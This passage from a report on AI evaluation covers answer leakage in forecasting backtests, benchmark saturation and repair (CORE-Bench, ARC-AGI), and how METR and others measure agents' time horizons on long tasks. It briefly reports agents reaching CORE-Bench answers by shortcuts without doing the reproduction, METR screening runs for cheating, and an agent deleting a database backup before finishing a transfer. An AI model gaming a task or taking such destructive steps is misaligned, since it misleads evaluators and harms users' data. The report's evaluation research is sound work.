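Wang and colleagues try to avoid both the gaps in a stored copy and the need to collect pages in advance. Their benchmark has 287 questions, to be answered as of 1 July 2026. Half of each search draws on about 20 million news pages that a web archive captured before that date, ranked by a program that uses only the archive. The other half comes from the live web. A language model reads each live page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds the page if it contains information from after that date or if its timing is unclear.

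Hiding the answer from the reviewer is important because a reviewer that has the answer can withhold good evidence from the agent simply because that evidence is correct. Another benchmark gives its filter the answer, and the filter withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast was right, even though it was published two days before the announcement.

When agents used only the live web, the reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. Wang and colleagues had the reviewer recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, and it found 14 (0.5%) that it had wrongly let through. But both reviews used the same model, so it may have missed the same leaks twice.

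In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used a different model for the audit. His agent has four protections: a date limit on the search engine, a model that screens the results, date limits on data tools, and a block on websites that might show the outcome. The auditing model flagged 341 of 2,272 results as leaks. The screening model had removed 320 of them, along with 577 results that the auditing model had not flagged. The 21 remaining leaks were 1.5% of the results the agent saw. The developers of the AIA Forecaster, another agent, reported a similar rate, 1.65%, in their own backtest.

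These rates sound reassuring, but an agent reads many results per question. Murphy's agent kept about 18 for each of the 76 questions on which it searched the web. If each result had an independent 1.5% chance of being a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24%

The audit flagged at least one page for 14 of the 76 questions, or 18%. Some of these may be false alarms. In one case, the auditor flagged a page about Ethiopia only because the title of a link on it contained a later date. Murphy also notes that a flagged page may not have affected the forecast. Still, the rate per question is a much better guide to the risk than the rate per page, and 18% is high enough to take seriously.

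Screening can also make a test too easy by removing misleading evidence. Suppose an article said in June that a merger was likely, and its publisher added a note in August that the merger had collapsed. A filter will discard the whole article because of the note, so the agent never sees the June report, which would have misled a forecaster at the time. Paleka and colleagues warn that this can make an agent look better than it is.

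Backtests therefore seem suitable for comparing two prompts, since both versions face the same questions and a small leak is likely to help both. But a version that reads more pages will also encounter more leaks. In Wang and colleagues' study of eight models, the number of pages a model read correlated at 0.83 with its improvement from searching. This probably reflects mostly legitimate research, but leaked pages would produce the same pattern.

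The case for live questions is much stronger when someone claims a system forecasts as well as people. Human forecasters in a live tournament couldn't have seen the outcome, so even a small leak in the model's backtest makes the comparison unfair. Liptay and colleagues note that others have documented leakage in the method behind the 2024 report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

### Models trained only on old text

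A more drastic solution is to use a model whose training data contains nothing about the period being forecast. Astral Codex Ten describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system as the dream experiment for testing long-range forecasts. A model whose training text ended in 1930 could forecast 1950, and a researcher could score the forecast the same day, while a live test of a 20-year forecast would take 20 years.

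One such model, Talkie, was trained only on data up to 1930, but Murphy considers it too small and too weak at reasoning and using tools to forecast reliably. Zhang and Stadie argue more generally that a clean stand-in for a current frontier model would need a cutoff before the earliest question in the backtest, which would leave it too outdated to represent the model under test. Testing such models could show whether forecasting decades ahead is possible, but their scores are poor evidence about today's systems. Researchers would also still choose the questions with hindsight, and would naturally ask about things that turned out to matter.

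### How much a leak is worth

Evidence that a model has seen some answers, as in the case of SWE-bench Verified, doesn't show how much its score rose. Zhang and Stadie derive an estimate for forecasts. They assume that a leak pulls the model's honest forecast *h* part of the way towards the outcome *o*:

forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × o

Here *w* is 0 if the model recalls nothing and 1 if it recalls the answer completely. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, and the Brier score squares it. The leak therefore removes a share of the honest Brier score equal to

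1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. A vague memory with *w* = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement a perfect memory would bring. The formula also implies that leaks help most when the outcome is a surprise. If the honest forecast is already 95%, even a perfect memory improves the score by only 0.0025.

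To test this, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of a small open model on news-style documents about 988 questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no effect. The formula's predictions were mostly close, but it overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

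An improvement of 0.01 is small compared with a perfect score, but the gaps on a leaderboard can be about the same size. For example, Liptay and colleagues' custom forecaster beat the best single agent by 0.011. The experiment used one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

### Settling a suspected case

The usual check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can wrongly flag a model that has not seen the answers. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome, and split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half. A model's training data is less out of date for events soon after the cutoff, which produces the same drop in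 scores over time as a leak would.

The absence of a drop in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove that nothing leaked, either. A model may be weaker on older questions for some other reason, and a leak could then raise its scores on them to match those on newer questions. Other researchers have found that when a language model wrote or reworded the questions, scores didn't drop after the cutoff even when the model being tested had seen the material.

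A better test would run the same model on matched questions from both periods, with and without search. The questions should be equally hard, judged for example by the market price at the time. The following Brier scores are invented:

| | No search | Sealed archive | Live search with a date limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the cutoff | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Events after the cutoff | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

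Without search, the model scores 0.05 better on the earlier events than on the later ones. To estimate how much of that gap comes from fresher knowledge, the tester runs an older model whose training ended before either period. If the older model scores 0.03 better on the same earlier events, the remaining 0.02 is the estimated leak from training. On events after the cutoff, whose outcomes the model can't have memorized, it scores 0.03 better with live search than with the sealed archive. Either the live web has better evidence or it leaks outcomes, and someone has to read the pages to tell which.

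The older model has to go out of date at about the same rate as the one under test. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak when they compared Qwen3.5 with GPT-5, which they had chosen for its similar pattern. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimated leak rose to 0.055. A poorly matched comparison model can therefore make a leak appear where there is none.

Another method looks for a sudden change in a model's performance at its training cutoff, because its knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas any memorised outcomes end at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems with known release dates. Relative to models with later cutoffs, GPT-4o's success rate was nine percentage points higher just before its own cutoff than just after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher. Neither model had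 a significant sudden change at any other date tested. This is strong evidence of contamination, because a general change in the problems' difficulty would be unlikely to coincide with each model's own cutoff.

The evidence on current forecasters is more mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the events, and found a jump of 0.078 in Brier score at its December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 of the 399 questions came from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump that could be chance. Wang and colleagues found little sign of memorised outcomes in the newer models they tested, the best of which had a Brier Index of only 55 without search. However, a model could remember a few answers and still average near 50, and a jump test isn't possible because all their questions are about events after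 the models' pretraining cutoffs.

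## Can a benchmark be built that does not saturate?

A benchmark can saturate even if none of its answers leak. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which major developers had used in their own reports, to find out how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. They call it stagnant if the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

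### The saturation index

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. If these scores are s₁ and s₅, and the test has *n* questions, then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, which they call the effective size, instead of the usual *n*. The tests range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and dividing by *n* would make the largest seem to have almost no uncertainty.

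Suppose that the best model scores 0.95, the fifth-best scores 0.92, and the test has 400 questions. The effective size is 20, so

SE = √[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 20] = 0.078

index = exp(−(0.03 / 0.078)²) = 0.86

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

The index depends heavily on the effective size. With the full 400 questions, the standard error would be 0.017 and the index would be 0.05, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore much better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

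The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Its formula doesn't include a ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Those models may still have much room to improve, but the test can't rank them.

### What delayed saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. In a statistical model that included all the properties, a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects.

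The effect of size is partly built into the index. For the same gap between models, a test with more questions has a smaller standard error and so a lower index. More questions help separate close models, but this result doesn't show that larger tests take longer to master.

Benchmarks with private test sets were no less likely to be saturated than those with public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, which is plausible because a model can get better at a kind of task without seeing the hidden examples. But only eight of the benchmarks were private, so the share of saturated benchmarks would have to differ by about 37 percentage points between the two groups to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a smaller but useful benefit.

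Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that was still unsaturated in the study's data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, has since verified a score of 97.5% on the first version, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so expert writing may delay saturation but evidently didn't prevent it there.

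Few of the 60 benchmarks test agents, and none is a business simulator or a forecasting tournament, so for these types of benchmark the strategies against saturation have to be judged mostly on other grounds.

### Harder questions and newer ones

The usual response to saturation is to write a harder test, but a test that takes years to design can saturate within months. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

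A very hard test is also of little use for comparing models at first, because a question helps to separate two models only if one gets it right and the other doesn't. When every model scores near zero, the test is as uninformative as when every model scores near 100%. Mixing easy and hard questions avoids this problem, but then only some of the questions are useful for comparing any two models.

Replacing the questions regularly makes them harder for models to memorise, but it doesn't make the test harder if the new questions resemble the old ones. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly and still has an index of 0.99. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming problems, has an index of 0.77. Replacing such questions every week would probably not change much, since models would still improve at that type of question.

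Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless recommend regular updates, and point to Dynabench, where people try to write questions that current models will get wrong. This changes the difficulty as well as the content, so it should work better, but Akhtar and colleagues support it with a qualitative argument and don't measure its effect.

### Competition, money and speed

Head-to-head play, as in Vending-Bench Arena, shows only who is ahead. If every agent becomes twice as good, their win rates stay the same.

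Separating closely matched agents also takes many games. A tester needs about 385 games to tell an agent that wins 55% of its games from one that wins 50% (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384). That is feasible for a quick card game but not for a simulated year of business. Some games also have a skill ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw.

Scores in money have no official maximum, but demand from the simulated customers limits them. In the earlier vending example, the agent buys a drink for $1 a can and sells 25 − 7.5 × price cans a day. Charging the reference price of $2 earns it a profit of $10 a day, which is 98% of the $10.21 it could make at the best price. It could earn more by bargaining with the wholesaler, but even if the cans were free, it could make at most $20.83 a day, by selling them at $1.67.

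A full simulator has many products, so its ceiling is harder to calculate. The leading agents in Vending-Bench still earn far less than the estimate for a strong human strategy. As they get closer to the real maximum, their balances will crowd together, and nobody will know whether the agents have stopped improving or the customers have no more money to spend. A designer can raise the ceiling by adding products or locations, but scores on the new test won't be comparable with the old ones.

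Speed has a similar limit. Suppose a training script takes 100 seconds, and 2 of those seconds are calculations that no rewrite can avoid. The largest possible speed-up is then 50-fold. An agent that achieves a 40-fold speed-up cuts the time to 2.5 seconds, only half a second above the minimum. In practice, the longest tasks in METR's suite also limit its time horizon, although that measure has no theoretical maximum either.

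### Chance that no forecaster can remove

Forecasting questions can always get harder, as Metaculus argues, but some of their difficulty is pure chance. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. Suppose half the questions have a true probability of 10% and the other half 40%. A perfect forecaster would average a Brier score of (0.09 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.165, which is only 59.4 on ForecastBench's index from 0 to 100.

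As a forecaster gets closer to this limit, more questions are needed to detect its remaining room for improvement. The table assumes that the questions are independent and that the forecaster is wrong by the same amount on each.

| Error in each forecast | Average Brier score | Questions needed to tell it from a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.1750 | about 260 |
| 5 points | 0.1675 | about 1,060 |
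| 2 points | 0.1654 | about 6,600 |

Halving the error requires four times as many questions. A real tournament is harder to interpret because nobody knows the true probabilities. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bot team and the professional team scored too closely on their 99 shared questions to tell which was better. Both may have been near the limit of possible accuracy, or they may have missed something that a better forecaster would have found.

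The most useful questions to write seem uncertain at first but become much clearer after good research.

### How CORE-Bench reached its ceiling

None of these strategies removes the ceiling, so designers also have to decide what to do when agents reach it. CORE-Bench is a good example because its developers kept studying the benchmark.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests computational reproducibility, which means getting a paper's results again by running its code on its data. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file but no instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group has the highest median in a chart. The test set has 45 tasks.

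In 2024 the best agent, GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, solved 22%, according to AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* Agents often failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software.

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the same scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, then ran it in Claude Code and got 78%. The developers checked his result and reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the grader had wrongly rejected valid answers to some tasks, for instance over tiny rounding differences. Correcting these errors and removing one task whose dataset was no longer online raised the score to 95%.

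So Opus 4.5's score more than doubled in about a week without any change to the model. Someone who saw only the 22% score from 2024 and the 95% score from 2025 would overestimate how much of the progress came from better models, because part of the rise came from a better scaffold and part from a more accurate test.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough check by some of the same researchers. They used language models to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then read the flagged logs themselves. Fifteen of the 45 tasks had errors, such as a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, the agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. For example, one task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting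 software assigns colours.

In total, 31 of the 45 tasks were faulty. Many of the faults did not show up in 2024 because agents got stuck on installation and never reached the point where the grader could be wrong. This is a good reason to publish logs and to recheck a benchmark when scores rise.

### The repaired version and new fields

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. It is saturated too. Opus 4.6 solved all of them with CORE-Agent, and several other agents missed only one. The index for the top five is about 0.85. Faults in the original test therefore do not fully explain its high scores.

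They also built an out-of-distribution set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, to test whether the ability carries over to material unlike the original benchmark's. Twelve agents, all using OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored between 84% and 100%. This is decent evidence that the ability isn't limited to the original fields, although the tasks have the same format and the agents had full access to the web, where the papers may be available.

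The task set is too small to show that the agents are equally good. By Nadgir and colleagues' own formula, the first and fifth agents would have to differ by about 29 percentage points to be distinguishable, so the "statistically indistinguishable" result mainly reflects the small number of tasks.

### What a saturated test can still measure

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ a lot in price. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4% on v1.1, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Someone with thousands of papers to check would care more about that saving than about solving one more task out of 39.

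Scores also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent at the same reasoning effort, while Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so an average can hide such differences long before a benchmark saturates.

To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents another five times each and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, though five agents are too few to establish a general pattern. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average confidence was only 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. It fell when commands had failed during the run, even though such failures were unrelated to the final result. Users therefore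 can't rely on the agent to point out which reproductions need checking, a problem that measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed.

### A trial with people

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the agents help people. Five researchers each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The papers came from a set of 20, half from machine learning and half from the social sciences, and random assignment determined who used the agent on which paper. The 50 sessions were limited to three hours each. People working by hand could search the web but not use generative AI.

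Sessions done by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent (p = 0.002). The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions done by hand hit the time limit and none of those with the agent did.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The trial therefore mostly compares a person with a supervised agent and gives less evidence about close collaboration. It also measures time but not correctness. Some of the papers may not be reproducible, so a fast session could have ended with a wrong result.

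The five participants co-authored the study and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations could have affected how quickly they worked. The papers also had to have available data and code that would run in under 45 minutes. A roughly twofold speed-up is believable for this kind of paper, but five people are too few to estimate the speed-up for researchers in general.

### When to retire a benchmark

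Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. CORE-Bench's developers had done something similar, setting aside a second group of papers and planning to test agents on it once a score passed 80%.

It is right to retire a benchmark when people use it only to rank the best models and it can no longer do so, or when a safety decision depends on models failing it and they no longer fail. A test with too many faults to repair, or with answers that models have already learnt, may give false confidence if it stays in use. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable to this, because regulators often can't update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

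A repaired test is still worth running if people need the task done. CORE-Bench v1.1 can show which agent is cheapest or whether an update has broken something, though it can't show which agent is most accurate. In one case, GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with an older version of Codex than with a newer one, a difference a developer might have missed after retiring the benchmark.

Repairing a benchmark makes its old scores harder to compare with new ones. The 22% from 2024 comes from a test with 31 faulty tasks, so a fair comparison with today's scores would require running the old agent again on v1.1.

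## Is a long task more than many short ones?

When agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, designers can make the tasks longer. Whether this tests anything new depends on why agents fail at long tasks. One view is that length only gives an agent more chances to slip, so its error rate on single steps is enough to predict its success at any length. The other is that long tasks require memory, replanning and recovery from mistakes, which short tasks don't test. In the canteen job, week seven is just one more week that could go wrong on the first view. On the second, it also tests whether the agent remembers the dairy's price from week one and has noticed that it overspent in week two.

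Both views fit an early observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then pⁿ, and the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s* is

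n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If its success rate rises to 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. A test of single steps would show a gain of half a percentage point, even though the length of task the agent can complete has doubled. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't.

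They also measured how many steps models could carry out in a single answer. The prompt listed common words, each with a number, and the model had to add up the numbers for a given series of words. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, so the long version is useful for comparing models even if a longer task only adds more chances to make an error.

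Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a person would need, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both Monday and Tuesday. In symbols, for a task of length *t* and a 50% time horizon *h*,

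success = 0.5^(t / h)

The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 is close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data are.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long people take. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from quality checks. Next, METR runs the agent on every task six times, checks the runs for cheating and records how often it succeeded. It then fits a logistic curve to the success rates, with the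 logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. This is the same as

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a β of about 0.58. The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 40% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, while a constant risk of failure would give it 25%.

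The human times are a weak point because METR treats each one as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum analysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

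### Where the suite runs out

The method also needs tasks that the agent fails, and METR's suite has few left for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and few of the longest have a measured human time. In June METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but considered none of them robust.

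*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. It found that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The longer tasks should allow the suite to measure longer time horizons. But if a task is both longer and more open-ended than another, a lower success rate on it doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

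### Why constant risk misses

If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant risk of failure, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27. Other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than a constant risk would predict. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant risk would make them only about three times shorter.

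OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar pattern on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026, its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If doubling the length squared the success rate, as constant risk implies, the rate for the longer tasks would be 21%.

This pattern could arise because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but it also appears if the risk of failure is constant within every task and tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For example, half of the tasks might be easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half might be hard, with a half-life of one hour.

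| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Average predicted by squaring the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | – |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 20% |

The average falls too slowly because the agent's success rate on the hard tasks is already close to zero and can barely fall further. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote, and METR's data show that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

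Human time may also measure difficulty unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. 80% horizons could also be fragile, because a small change in success rate would move them a long way where the curve is nearly flat.

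People's success on METR's tasks also falls more slowly than a constant risk of failure implies. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. If the risk were constant, their success rate would halve every 1.5 hours, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which seems to be a mistake.) The slower fall may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

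### What two runs of the same task reveal

In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' risk of failure declines during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon curves can't support this conclusion. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve is equally compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, because variation between tasks can make all three produce the same curve.

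Zhao's way round this is to look at repeated runs. If the risk within each task is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at two-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at four-hour tasks. In the table above, the chance of two successes on a two-hour task is

(0.92² + 0.25²) / 2 = 0.45

which matches the average for four hours. If double successes are more common than this, the risk rises with length.

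Zhao applied the test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For all five leading models in the first data release, double successes were significantly more common than constant risk implies. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the second release, nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern on the full set of tasks, but none did on the subset with measured human times.

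This result is suggestive at best. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. The result could also mean that an eight-hour task is more than twice as hard for an agent as a four-hour one, without the agent getting worse as it works. Zhao is also the preprint's only author and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code.

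### Do errors cause more errors?

A designer who controls the length of a task can watch for changes during a run. In another version of their experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers assigned to the words. The prompt listed every number and the user chose each word, so the model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

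The models in this version answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell during the run, so a forecast that assumes the first turn's success rate throughout is far too optimistic.

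To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected all the errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong totals instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose. The model's own mistakes therefore made new mistakes more likely, an effect that testing each step separately could not have revealed.

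The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. This is good evidence that the problem isn't built into language models. Adding numbers is much simpler than running a canteen, though, and an agent that can ignore a wrong total may still be unable to undo a bad order.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on several tasks at different lengths. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of chains with 8 links but only 13% of those with 16. If the risk of failure were the same at every link, it would have completed 76% of the longer chains. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, when constant risk would predict 45%. Differences in difficulty between chains can't explain why success fell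 faster than predicted, because mixing easy and hard chains makes it fall more slowly than constant risk implies.

Mittal's simpler tasks also suggest that memory matters, because success fell faster with task length when the agent got a shortened history. But in an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, removing the history helped. Old messages may contain both useful facts and misleading errors, so whether an agent should keep them probably depends on the task.

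Mittal's measurements are more useful than the forecasts based on them. The paper predicts 42% success on 8-step tasks from an average success rate of 61% per step, but its own formula gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

### Different failures in longer tasks

If a long task were only many short ones, agents would fail at it more often, but for the same reasons. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, which introduced the HORIZON benchmark, looked at why agents failed at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The benchmark measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it, so a task doesn't count as longer if an agent repeats a failed click 50 times. Finding and buying headphones under a price limit, for example, takes at least eight actions.

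The designers lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks before changing a file, or by joining separate tasks, such as stacking some cubes and then lining up a sphere. A model judge sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories, including misread instructions, false assumptions and forgotten constraints. As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures became dominant. In one planning failure, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before finishing the transfer.

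*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* concludes that larger models alone won't be enough. The shift in causes is evidence for the second view, but it is weaker than it looks, because longer tasks give an agent more time to forget constraints and more steps to plan, and so more opportunities for these failures. People also checked the judge on only 40 runs, too few to be confident about seven categories at several lengths.

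In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues had agents discover hidden rules in three simulated environments. Runs averaged more than 60 tool calls in the standard setting and more than 400 in the longest. People scored much higher than the agents, and simply scaling up didn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues identified eight types of error, which they attribute to gaps in basic abilities and to "in-context locking", apparently a tendency to stick to what is already in the context. The human scores show that the tasks are feasible, but not that their length causes the agents' failures, because discovering hidden rules may be hard for agents in short tasks too.

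LongCLI-Bench, a set of 20 long programming tasks, found that most failures happened early. A constant risk of error at each step also predicts this, so early failures do not by themselves rule out explanations based on fading memory. With a 1% risk at each of 200 steps, 57% of the runs that fail make their first error in the first third, because fewer runs survive to fail later. Early failures also mean most runs give little information about how the agent handles the later stages. RE-Bench avoids part of this problem by scoring progress under different time budgets.

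### Running the same steps apart and together

The direct way to settle the question is to run the same sub-tasks separately and joined. For the canteen, that means three tests:

| Test | What the agent faces |
|---|---|
| Ten separate weeks | Correct records at the start and no earlier messages |
| Ten linked weeks, with corrections | A long history, but the designer repairs the accounts and stock every Monday |
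| Ten linked weeks | A long history and the results of its own mistakes |

Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of separate weeks. If each linked week carries the same independent 5% risk of failure, the agent should get through ten of them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A lower rate would mean that linking the weeks makes them harder, and the version with corrections would show whether the agent's own mistakes were responsible. A higher rate would suggest that the agent repairs some errors before the final result.

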